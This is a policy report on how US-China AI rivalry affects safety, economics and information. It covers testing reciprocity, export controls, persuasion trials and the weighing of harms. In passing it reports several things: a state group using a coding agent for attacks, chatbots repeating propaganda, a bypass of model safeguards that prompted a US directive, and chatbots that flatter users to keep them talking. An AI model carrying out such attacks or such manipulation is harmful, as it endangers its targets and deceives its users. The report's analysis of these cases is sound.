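Three jurisdictions, A, B and C, can accept each other's tests in six directions, because A may accept B's tests without B accepting A's. If B and C both accept A's tests, and A accepts B's, three of the six directions are open. The score is then 50%, and a developer that tests in A can sell in all three jurisdictions. If A instead accepts only B's tests, B only C's and C only A's, the score is still 50%, but the developer needs two tests to sell in all three. The smallest number of tests needed to sell everywhere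 is therefore a useful addition to the score.

For incidents, suppose A records 20 serious cases in a year and B and C record 10 each. If each government reported every case to the other two, there would be 80 notifications. If A sends only 12, B sends 8 and C sends 2, the sharing rate is 22 out of 80, or 27.5%. If C then stops recording incidents altogether, the rate rises to 20 out of 60, or 33%, even though everyone knows less. Researchers would need an independent count of incidents, such as one based on news reports, to notice that C had stopped recording.

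The overlap between A and C might always have been low because their legal systems are different, so we can't conclude from these numbers that rivalry caused the fragmentation. Changes over time are more informative. If the overlap between A and C fell from 40% to 25% after a dispute over chips, while the overlap between A and B fell from 55% to 50%, the rivalry might account for 10 points of the 15-point drop. As with testing times, this estimate assumes that both pairs would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

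### The case for different rules

Uniform rules can also be dangerous, because every country would share the same mistakes. Suppose a test misses a danger 20% of the time. If three countries rely on that one test, they all miss the danger 20% of the time. If they use three different tests, each with the same 20% miss rate but independent errors, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But the countries get this benefit only if they test the same model and tell each other what they find. Otherwise, each country still has a 20% chance of missing the danger. Real tests may also miss the same dangers if they use similar questions.

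This is a good argument for using different methods, but not for refusing to share results or consider foreign evidence. The same applies to the argument that different rules let countries experiment. Governments can learn from each other's policies only if they measure the results in comparable ways. Even then, comparison may be difficult because developers sell the same models in many countries, so a strict rule in one place can make models safer elsewhere.

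That spillover is a reason to let some jurisdictions go further than others. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls one version of it the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow the EU's strict rules worldwide because separate versions of a product would cost more. An American developer that tests a model for biological dangers to satisfy the EU already has the results for its customers at home. But the effect only works if access to the stricter market is worth the cost of complying. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and a developer can also keep a model out of Europe. Where China and the United States shut out each other's models, developers in one country have little reason to follow the other's strict rules.

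A common minimum standard might preserve most of the advantages of variety. Finlay cites aviation, where governments set up a UN agency in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules. She credits the common framework with helping to cut accident rates dramatically, though better aircraft and navigation must have helped too. Under the agency's founding treaty, countries recognise each other's certificates that an aircraft is fit to fly, if the certificates meet minimum standards. The Soviet Union joined in 1970, during the Cold War, so rivals can accept such a system. But unlike aircraft inspectors, who can agree on what a cracked wing looks like, AI testers have no agreed way to measure how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

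## What economic and informational harms does the same rivalry cause?

Rivalry between the United States and China reduces output by blocking useful trade and by making countries pay separately for things they could have shared. Estimates of the cost of general splits in trade and technology range from 0.2% to about 7% of world output, but none isolates the effect of competition over AI. Rivalry also has economic benefits, such as cheaper models, and these could outweigh the costs if the split remains partial. The informational harms are harder to measure. Experiments show that AI can change people's minds, but they don't show that any government has used it to do so on a large scale.

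### How restrictions reduce output

An export control destroys value when it stops a sale that would have benefited both sides. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and a Chinese company could earn $50,000 with it. If the United States bans the sale and nobody makes the chip, the world loses $40,000. If the manufacturer instead sells it to a European company that can earn $35,000 with it, the loss is $15,000. Lost sales to China are therefore a poor measure of lost value.

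ITIF, an American think tank that wants to keep chip controls to a minimum, models their effects in *Decoupling Risks* (2025). In its most extreme scenario, American chipmakers can sell nothing to China and lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Companies elsewhere gain about $76 billion of this, including $21 billion for companies in South Korea and $9 billion for those in China, so most of the loss is a transfer from American companies to foreign ones.

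The harm to research could last longer. ITIF estimates that a complete ban would lead American chipmakers to cut research spending by 24%, or $14 billion, because they would have less revenue. Their foreign competitors might spend some of their new revenue on research, so the worldwide fall would probably be smaller. Actual controls are also narrower than a complete ban.

The controls are meant to limit China's computing power, which these figures don't measure. Zhipu's delayed releases in 2026 suggest that they do so to some extent. However, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers have adapted their algorithms, enforcement has gaps, and the grey market is growing faster than regulators can contain it. According to Brookings, China is also trying to build almost every part of the chip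 supply chain at home. If it succeeds, American companies may permanently lose the Chinese market in exchange for a temporary delay in China's progress.

China's chip programme is an example of duplicated investment, where a country pays for its own version of something it could have bought. Satellite navigation is an older example. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how the United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal, and Europe, Russia and China then spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Europe did so even though it was an American ally.

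Duplicating the most advanced AI models would be harder, because the cost of training them grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country that matched the leaders today would have to spend 8 to 43 times as much three years from now to keep up. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller countries run downloadable models on their own computers and pool their resources, instead of training models to rival the best American ones. Their article has not been peer reviewed.

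Duplication wastes some resources but also has benefits. A second navigation system is useful if the first one fails, and a second AI developer can offer lower prices. Some duplication would happen even without rivalry between states, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all train similar models in the same country.

Separate rules add compliance costs. After the June 2026 US directive on Anthropic's models, Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Compliance Week describes American and Chinese release procedures that companies may have to follow at the same time. If each country's procedure cost a developer a hypothetical $2 million, each one would take 0.2% of revenue from a company with $1 billion in sales, but 20% from one with $10 million. The smaller company might stay out of one market, leaving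 customers there with less choice.

### Losing access to a model

The June directive briefly cut off foreign users' access. Companies that had built Claude Fable 5 into their work had to stop mid-task, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers usually had no contractual remedy.

The cost of a cut-off depends on how good the next-best model is and how long it takes to switch. Suppose a company earns $1,000 a day more with the best model than it would without AI, and $900 a day more with the next best. If the best model is unavailable for 18 days and switching takes three, the company loses $3,000 while it switches and $1,500 over the other 15 days, or $4,500 in total. With enough notice to switch in advance, it would have lost only $1,800, so most of its loss comes from the suddenness of the withdrawal.

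Countries that lose access to an advanced AI model may also find it harder to defend their networks. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an IBM study in which organisations that used AI and automation extensively for security saved over $2 million per breach on average. This is weak evidence about the effect of losing one model, because the study covered many other tools, and organisations that buy such tools may be better protected anyway.

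American companies would bear similar costs if Washington banned Chinese models. According to MacCarthy, Airbnb reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the delivery company DoorDash and the legal software company Harvey also use Chinese models. He also cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, which offers developers a choice of models. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually willing to switch to cheaper models, so the share among all businesses could be lower.

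A cut-off can also hurt the country that imposes it. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not rely on models that might disappear overnight. A commentary from CEPA, an American think tank, argues that customers in Europe and Asia are now looking for more reliable suppliers, including Chinese ones. If so, a measure meant to protect American security could increase China's share of the market.

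It is unclear how much of this episode to blame on rivalry. The Commerce Department reportedly acted because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. In a statement quoted by software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the problem and that other models had the same abilities. MacCarthy thinks suspicion of China was at least part of the motive. But a government worried only about criminals might also have restricted the models, though perhaps not just for foreigners.

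### What the estimates cover

Most estimates of the cost of fragmentation cover trade or technology as a whole. *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues, 2021) models how cutting technological links between countries affects growth. Air Freight News reports an estimate by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from the same year in *IMF's Berger warns China tech decoupling would slash global GDP*. Later figures come from the IMF's *The High Cost of Global Economic Fragmentation* (2023), an IMF staff note reported by Daily Sabah, the head of the World Trade Organization as quoted by VOV World, and the World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026). Only *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of restricted access to AI itself.

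| Source | Subject | Scenario and horizon | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF research, 2021 | Technology in general | The United States, China and possibly Europe stop sharing technology | About 5% of GDP in many countries |
| IMF, 2023 | Trade in general | Limited to severe fragmentation, long term | 0.2% to 7% of world output |
| IMF, 2023 | Trade and technology | Severe fragmentation plus a technological split | 8% to 12% of output in some countries |
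| WTO, 2025 | Trade in general | Two trading blocs, longer term | Up to 7% of world output |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Trade and finance | Policies already in force, each year | $213 billion to $307 billion |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Trade and finance | Hypothetical worst case | 6.4% of world output |
| Cerutti and colleagues, 2025 | AI | Poorer countries have half the access to AI, after 10 years | About 1% of GDP in those countries |

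The IMF's range for trade runs from 0.2% to 7% because its scenarios differ so much, so a single number from that range is not very informative. In the IMF's research, a technological split costs more than tariffs because countries stop exchanging knowledge, which slows productivity growth. The estimate of 5% was about ten times the global cost of the tariffs that the United States and China had imposed on each other, which Bloomberg's *IMF’s Berger warns China tech decoupling would slash global GDP* (2021) put at about 0.4% of GDP.

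The baselines differ too. The 2021 research predates the broad American chip controls of October 2022, whereas the World Economic Forum counts restrictions already in force. Some of the loss forecast in 2021 may therefore be part of the Forum's current cost, so the two figures should not be added.

Daily Excelsior's *Trade and Financial fragmentation spreads beyond rivals as costs mount* reports that the Forum's worst case, a complete split between East and West, would cost up to $6.9 trillion. If that is 6.4% of world output, the current cost of $213 billion to $307 billion is between 0.2% and 0.3%. The Forum's figures also include barriers between allies, such as those affecting the EU, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and rivalry with China can't explain all of these. Axios' *The global economy is still on a path to slower growth* (2025) reports an IMF projection that returning tariffs to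 their level before Trump took office could raise global growth by about 0.3 percentage points. Rivalry can't explain all of these tariffs either, because Trump has imposed them on friends as well as rivals.

### The cost of restricted access to AI

Cerutti and colleagues start with an assumed boost to productivity from AI and adjust it for each region. The boost depends on how many of the region's jobs AI could affect, how well prepared the region is, and how much access it has to chips, data and other technology. The value for access is normally 1. In the restricted scenario, it stays at 1 for China and the advanced economies but falls to 0.5 for other emerging economies and low-income countries, which halves AI's boost to their productivity.

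In the optimistic version of the model, AI raises world output by almost 4% over ten years, and the restriction lowers the gain in poorer countries by about 1 percentage point. In the cautious version, AI raises world output by only 1.3%, so the loss would be about 0.3 points if it shrank in proportion. The affected countries produce roughly a fifth of world output, so even the larger loss is only about 0.2% of world output. It matters more to those countries, which are poorer and would gain less from AI even without the restriction.

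China keeps full access in the scenario, so this is not an estimate of what American controls cost China. The model also doesn't specify why other countries have less access. Export controls might be the reason, but a shortage of money, electricity or data centres would have the same effect in the model.

A working paper by Toledo and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation*, examines investment in AI between rival countries. In the model, holding foreign assets costs more when two countries are further apart politically. If b is the amount a household holds abroad and G is the political distance between the countries, from 0 to 1, the extra cost is

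½ × κ × (1 + γG) × b².

Here κ is the cost between fully aligned countries, and γ measures how strongly political distance adds to it. If γ is 1, an invented value, the cost is twice as high between complete opponents as between fully aligned countries. Less foreign money then reaches the countries that need it to buy AI equipment. Firms can borrow only against the equipment and buildings they own, so those that invest less can also borrow less later. Because these effects reinforce each other, losses rise faster than political distance. Poorer households and countries that are behind in AI lose most.

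Some countries between the two blocs can gain for a while. Toledo and Montes-Rojas cite evidence that American supply chains have shifted towards Vietnam, Mexico and India. But these "connector" countries benefit most when the split is moderate, and their gains shrink as it nears a complete break.

### What rivalry gives back

Some of the best evidence of gains concerns price and efficiency. Brookings reports that Chinese laboratories try to get more out of limited computing power and make models cheaper to run. Cerutti and colleagues think that DeepSeek's cheaper methods could help poorer countries catch up, even without the best chips. American companies that use Chinese open models benefit too. But export controls are only one reason Chinese developers focus on efficiency. They also lack money and compete with each other.

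Rivalry can also fund research whose benefits spread far beyond the military. The internet grew out of a network that the US Defense Department paid for in the late 1960s, during the Cold War. Cerutti and colleagues cite studies suggesting that information and communication technology produced 30 to 50% of the growth in labour productivity in advanced economies in the 1990s and early 2000s. The Cold War accounts for at most part of this growth, because companies did much of the later work and someone might have built a similar network anyway.

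The largest possible gain from rivalry is getting useful AI sooner. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) estimates that AI could make world output 12 to 13% higher by 2040, according to a summary by eTrade for all. If that gain builds up evenly from 2025, it adds about 0.8% of world output each year. Having AI one year earlier would then be worth about that much in each year until 2040, or roughly $860 billion a year at the size of the world economy implied by the Forum's figures.

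On these assumptions, rivalry would have to bring AI forward by only three to four months to offset what the Forum estimates fragmentation costs now, but by about eight years to offset the cost of a complete split. A limited rivalry could therefore pay for itself economically, but a complete split almost certainly could not. A complete split would also slow AI development by keeping chips, researchers and ideas apart.

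This comparison is rough. The Forum's figure includes many restrictions unrelated to AI, and the WTO's gain is a scenario, not a forecast. We also do not know how many months rivalry adds or removes. Competing companies would probably spend heavily on AI even if governments did not care who was ahead. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) credits demand for AI with lifting countries in the technology supply chain, but this demand comes from AI investment in general.

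It is therefore unclear whether AI rivalry alone has a net economic cost or benefit. The chip controls and each side's restrictions on the other's models are the economic effects most clearly due to rivalry. Tariffs, barriers between allies, and poor countries' lack of data centres mostly have other causes.

### Influence operations and propaganda

An influence operation is an organised and often covert attempt to change what people believe. Its activity is the content its operators produce, its reach is how many people see that content, and its effect is how much the content changes their beliefs or behaviour. An operation could have high activity but little reach or effect if it published a million posts that only 10,000 people read and nobody believed.

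Threat reports are most useful for documenting activity. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that accounts probably run from China had used ChatGPT to write posts and comments for several social media sites. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI had generally not brought such operations more engagement. OpenAI can see how people use its own models but not how they use models downloaded from elsewhere, so it may miss larger operations. It also has a commercial interest in reporting that misuse of its products has little effect.

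Anthropic's November 2025 report on a Chinese state-sponsored group is more detailed, but it concerns espionage rather than persuasion. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group used Anthropic's coding agent for 80 to 90% of the tactical work in attacks on about 30 organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, so here too the effect was small relative to the amount of AI activity. The operators also had to check the results because the model sometimes invented them.

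States can also fill the web with propaganda to influence what chatbots tell people. A chatbot may absorb this material in training or find it when searching the web for an answer. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a pro-Russian network, about a third of the time.

A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found that chatbots repeated the disinformation much less often, in about 5% of answers. It suggested that chatbots mainly cite such sites when few reliable sources cover a question. The results may differ because NewsGuard tested claims it already knew the network was spreading, and some of its prompts invited a false answer. Neither test measured how many people ask chatbots these questions or believe the answers.

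### What persuasion trials measure

Controlled trials can measure the effect of a conversation more directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system. In the first experiment, the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

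The table shows how far each group of people moved opinions compared with the control, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

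AI's own effect was therefore about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After 43 of them trained against the AI that had beaten them, their effect rose to 9.7 points, still about 4 points behind AI.

AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and limited it to replies of similar length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims, down from 37 without these limits.

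Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims they had heard. Both patterns could help a government that wants to spread falsehoods, but the experiment did not assign people to hear true or false claims, so it can't show that true and false claims persuade equally well.

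In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and AI raised 21.3 pence more. The effect thus extended to a real decision, but at most £1 was at stake and participants decided immediately after the conversation.

### Why a trial is not a campaign

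Much of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

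A campaign also has to find people who will talk to it. The trial's participants were paid, while most people who receive a political message from a stranger can ignore it. Suppose a government contacts a million people and 1% of them have a full conversation. If the effect on those 10,000 people is the same as in the trial, average opinion among the million moves by 0.13 points at first and by 0.02 points several months later.

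The trial's control group discussed a non-political topic, but in a real campaign people also hear from newspapers, friends and opponents. If an opposing campaign uses equally persuasive AI, their effects may partly cancel out. But repeated conversations might sustain the effect, and a small shift could decide a very close election.

AI's main advantage for a government may be its low cost. At the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid the canvassers, 10,000 conversations of 14 minutes each would cost about £330,000 in wages. AI could hold the same conversations for far less, and could hold many at once. A state could run campaigns that it would never have hired people for, so comparing how persuasive AI and humans are in a single conversation may understate AI's effect.

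None of the persuasion measured in these trials can be attributed to rivalry between states. The participants discussed British policies and a charity, and no government was trying to influence them. States ran influence operations long before they competed over AI, and Russia would have reasons to spread propaganda about Ukraine no matter which country led in AI. To attribute a share of the harm to AI rivalry, researchers would need evidence that this rivalry led a government to run an operation it otherwise wouldn't have, or a developer to release a persuasive model with weaker safeguards.

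### Misleading claims about national capabilities

Exaggeration and secrecy about AI capabilities are more closely connected to rivalry, because each government decides how fast to go partly by guessing how far the other has got. DeepSeek estimated a two-month gap and CAISI estimated eight months, so a government that believed the wrong one could badly misjudge how much time it had.

According to an opinion article from AEI, an American think tank, a Chinese model released in June 2026 might match Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity and let China's government bypass many American defences. Tests can check such claims. The joint American and British test of a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, included 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the best earlier open model. It never gained full control (the ability to run any code it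 chose), while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 on average, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. This doesn't disprove the claim about the June model, but it suggests that the best Chinese open models were still well behind on this kind of attack.

Even a careful test can mislead people who ignore its conditions. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so ordinary users could not have got the same results. A foreign government that overlooked this might overestimate how much the released American models would help an attacker.

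Developers also have commercial reasons to make their models sound powerful. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI companies need to keep attracting investment, and that some of their announcements about dangerous abilities may serve this purpose. Companies would exaggerate even without rivalry between states, but rivalry gives governments a reason to act on exaggerated claims, and companies a reason to describe foreign models as threats when they want public money or lighter rules.

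Secrecy makes it easier for governments to misread each other. The Commerce Department published no criteria for its June directive, so other governments could not tell whether Anthropic's models had revealed a serious new danger or Washington had overreacted. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out in Lawfare that the United States had never applied export controls to an AI model itself, rather than the chips used to train it. Beijing could read the directive as evidence of a breakthrough and speed up its own work, even if the real reason was a flaw in the safeguards.

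Beliefs about a rival can shape policy for years. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American officials adopted the October 2022 chip controls partly because they feared that China might reach artificial general intelligence first and would gain unspecified advantages from it. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the opposite mistake, a belief in Washington that the United States had a secure advantage over China.

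Overestimating a rival could also reduce safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a front-runner with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8 accepts a 75% chance of disaster. If exaggerated reports convince the front-runner that its lead is only 0.1, it halves its safety level, and the chance of disaster rises to 87.5% even though its rival has made no progress. Underestimating the rival would make the front-runner more careful, but it might then lose to a rival that had taken fewer precautions.

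## How can losses of safety be weighed against economic and informational harms?

To weigh a loss of safety against economic and informational harms, analysts have to estimate how much rivalry between states adds to each harm, then decide how much each kind of harm matters compared with the others. Better evidence can improve the estimates, but how many lost dollars are as bad as one death is partly a value judgement. That judgement can change which harm ranks worst. With the same estimates, the loss of safety can rank worst if a death counts as $13 million, and economic harm can rank worst if it counts as $3 million.

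### How much harm rivalry adds

For one kind of harm, the loss attributable to rivalry is

L = (p − q) × S,

where p is the chance of the harm with rivalry, q is the chance without it, and S is its severity. The counterfactual chance, q, is the hardest of the three to estimate. Suppose rivalry raises the chance of a major cyberattack from 4% to 5%, and the attack would cost $50 billion. The attributable loss is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. The other 4% would exist anyway, because criminals attack banks and hospitals whether or not governments compete.

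Rivalry can also make a harm more severe. If developers' haste made the same attack harder to stop and raised its cost from $50 billion to $60 billion, the loss would be 0.05 × 60 − 0.04 × 50, or $1 billion. Benefits count as negative losses, so any savings from rivalry making models cheaper reduce the economic total.

Some harms fit more than one category. If a poorly tested model shuts down a port, the lost trade is an economic harm caused by a safety failure. One way to avoid counting this loss twice is to classify harms by how rivalry caused them. Trade lost because the port shut down would then count as a loss of safety, while trade lost to an export ban would count as economic harm.

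### Competition is a cause, not another harm

Competition shouldn't be added to the total as a separate harm, because the damage it causes is already counted. Suppose rivalry raises the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack from 10% to 13%. An analyst who adds "AI race, 3%" to "cyberattack, 13%" gets 16%, but the chance of an attack is still 13%, which already includes the 3 points due to rivalry.

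Competition does have some costs of its own, such as the money two countries spend on duplicate chip factories. These belong under economic harm.

### What 272 experts expected

The best-known attempt to compare AI risks lists competition as a risk alongside its possible effects. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks in a Delphi study, published in June 2026. In this kind of study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This one had three rounds, and 214 experts completed all of them.

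In MIT FutureTech's study, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. The business-as-usual scenario assumed that organisations and governments would keep their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. The other scenario assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce those risks.

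The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
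| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 7% |

The last figure for false information comes from *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, an article on the trade site PPC Land. The figure calls for some caution because the article misreports which risk the experts most often named as a top concern.

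Two other categories are economic. Inequality and unemployment had an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe even with mitigations. The devaluation of human effort, such as falling demand for human artists, had at least a 5% chance, as did every other risk on the list.

These numbers don't show that competition is worse than false information. The severity scores differ by only 0.05 points, and the intervals for catastrophe overlap between 12.0% and 18.1%. Experts were asked only about subjects they claimed to know, so different experts rated each risk, and part of any difference may come from who answered.

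The categories also miss many of the effects of rivalry between states. None of the economic categories covers export controls or duplicated investment. "False information" covers only falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently. Government propaganda belongs to a separate category for disinformation and surveillance, which about 22% of the experts chose as one of their top three concerns.

Several experts treated competition as a cause of other harms. One raised their scores after concluding that "quite severe harm scenarios can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics", such as developers cutting corners on safety. Another said that governance failure, which is also on the list, directly causes racing. A third blamed competition for chatbots that tell users whatever keeps them talking, and connected this to a teenager's suicide, though that example concerns firms competing for customers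 rather than states. Adding the 16.6% to the percentages for weapons or dangerous capabilities would count some of the same disasters twice.

Some of the AI experts on the panel nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. About 43% of the panel came from North America, 36% from Europe and only 8% from Asia, which is a particular weakness on a subject involving China. Saeri and colleagues also didn't choose people for their forecasting record. In earlier forecasting tournaments, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters did. The percentages are therefore better evidence of what worried specialists expect than of how often such disasters will happen.

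### Mitigation is not the absence of rivalry

The second scenario adds precautions but keeps the rivalry, so the fall from 16.6% to 7% does not measure the loss attributable to rivalry. Two governments could compete just as hard while both required tests before release, and they might require none even if there were no rivalry.

The fall may also have more to do with firms than with states. One expert thought developers could easily slow the race by setting up a jointly owned insurance company and policing each other through it, but was "less certain about the situation at the international level". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that a race between states is harder to slow because people in a country that restricts dangerous AI may still be at risk from a country that does not.

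Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigations short, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. Risks that started high also had more room to fall. The study can't separate these explanations from a belief that mitigations work especially well against competition.

A future survey could ask the same experts to rate each harm with and without rivalry between governments, and in each case with and without mitigations. The difference between the ratings with and without rivalry would be an estimate of the loss attributable to rivalry, though it would still be expert opinion. Comparing all four ratings would also indicate whether the experts expect mitigations to achieve less when governments compete.

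### What a life is worth on the severity scale

A severity scale rates different kinds of harm on one set of levels. Placing deaths and dollars at the same level implies an exchange rate between them, even if the scale's designers didn't intend one. Saeri and colleagues adapted their scale from existing frameworks. The last column of this table shows the amount of money at each end of a level divided by the number of people at the same end.

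| Level | People harmed | Financial loss | Implied value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | About $1 million |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | $10,000 at the top |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | $100,000 at the bottom |

The implied value falls by a factor of 100 between level 3 and the top of level 4, then rises tenfold at level 5. Part of that rise comes from a revision to the scale. Experts who tried it out thought its original catastrophe threshold of $10 billion was too low, so Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion but left the number of deaths unchanged. The revision also left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

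Governments use much higher values when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.2 million in 2023. This figure is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not on the price of a particular person's life. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $132 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death.

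At the official value of $13.2 million per death, a million deaths are as bad as losing $13.2 trillion, or 132 times the scale's financial threshold for a catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion is as bad as about 7,600 deaths, but the scale rates the loss as "catastrophic" and the deaths as only "severe". By this standard, the scale overstates economic harms relative to deaths.

The official values have problems too. They are based on how people respond to small risks, such as how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs, and may not apply to disasters that kill millions. They also differ between countries. British transport officials use a value of a little over £2 million, less than a quarter of the American one. People in poorer countries have less money to spend on avoiding danger, so this method usually puts a lower value on their lives, which many people find unacceptable.

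Political harms are even harder to convert. The scale puts "authoritarian lock-in", a dictatorship that nobody can remove, at the same level as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that 100 million deaths might be a closer match.

Ordinary losses can also add up to the financial threshold. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year, a "catastrophe" that could happen even while society as a whole prospered. Two comments on cybercrime and scams used a threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading the $100 billion over five years. Experts who gave the same percentage may therefore have been thinking of very different outcomes, such as a million deaths or many separate frauds.

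Another problem is that the average severity score treats the levels as equally spaced. A risk certain to cause level 3 harm scores 3, and so does a risk with an equal chance of causing level 1 or level 5 harm. At the lower end of each level's financial range, the expected loss is $1 million for the first risk and $50 billion for the second.

### Other ways to compare harms

Saeri and colleagues' scale is only one option, and each alternative moves the value judgement somewhere else.

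- Money values: analysts convert every harm into dollars. This makes totals easy to compare, but informational harm has no market price. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to avoid it, or estimate what it would cost to repair, such as by rerunning an election. A harm that is cheap to repair may still be serious if nobody notices it in time.
- Weighted scores: analysts score each harm from 0 to 100 and multiply the scores by weights. The weights have to match the ends of the scales. A loss of $4 billion scores 40 if the scale ends at $10 billion, but only 4 if it ends at $100 billion. If the weight stays the same, economic harm counts for a tenth as much, although nobody has changed their mind about it.
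- Ranking without a common unit: if one policy causes less harm than another of all three kinds, it is better whatever the weights. But policies usually involve trade-offs. Counting how many kinds of harm favour each policy can then fail, because policy A may beat B on two of the three, B may beat C on two, and C may beat A on two.
- Limits: a government can decide that some risks are too high whatever the economic gain. Saeri and colleagues say that many frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years (about 2% a year) "intolerable", and cite guidance on dam safety. Someone still has to choose the limit and decide how much to spend on meeting it.

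Money values or weighted scores are probably most useful when analysts also publish the harms in their original units. A reader who disagrees with the value assigned to a life can then substitute a different value.

### What Gini-based measures add

In September 2026, Giudici and colleagues tried to compare harms without assuming that severity levels are equally spaced. They adapted the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, to measure how unequally AI incidents are spread among severity levels.

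They used the incidents in the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Each incident has ratings for ten kinds of harm, and each kind has three ratings: one for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one for harm that the classifier inferred from the description. For one kind of harm, let aᵢₛ be the number of incidents at severity level i on rating s, and let āₛ be the average number per level. With n = 5 levels and d = 3 ratings, their main index is

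R = (1 / 2dn²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ √(Σₛ (aᵢₛ − aⱼₛ)² / āₛ²).

The double sum compares every level with every other. R is 0 if the incidents are spread evenly across the levels, and it rises as they gather at any one level. R would be about 0.462 whether every incident had the lowest rating on all three counts or the highest.

Environmental harm has the highest R of the ten, at 0.461, so almost every incident has the same environmental rating, which is low. On another measure in the paper, which rises when more incidents have high ratings, environmental harm comes last for direct harm. Malicious content, such as hate speech, comes first for direct harm on that measure but last on R.

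Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high R doesn't mean greater severity, but they suggest that the harms with the highest values may deserve a closer look when governments set priorities. This seems a poor use of the index, because a harm can rank highest by being negligible in nearly every incident. Their severity measure is more relevant, but it covers only reported incidents and doesn't indicate which of them rivalry caused.

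### Growth against catastrophe

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, avoids the scale problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) by measuring both growth and the risk of extinction by their effect on people's wellbeing. In his basic example, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of human extinction. A year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Using AI for another year is worthwhile if

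growth > risk of extinction × value of life.

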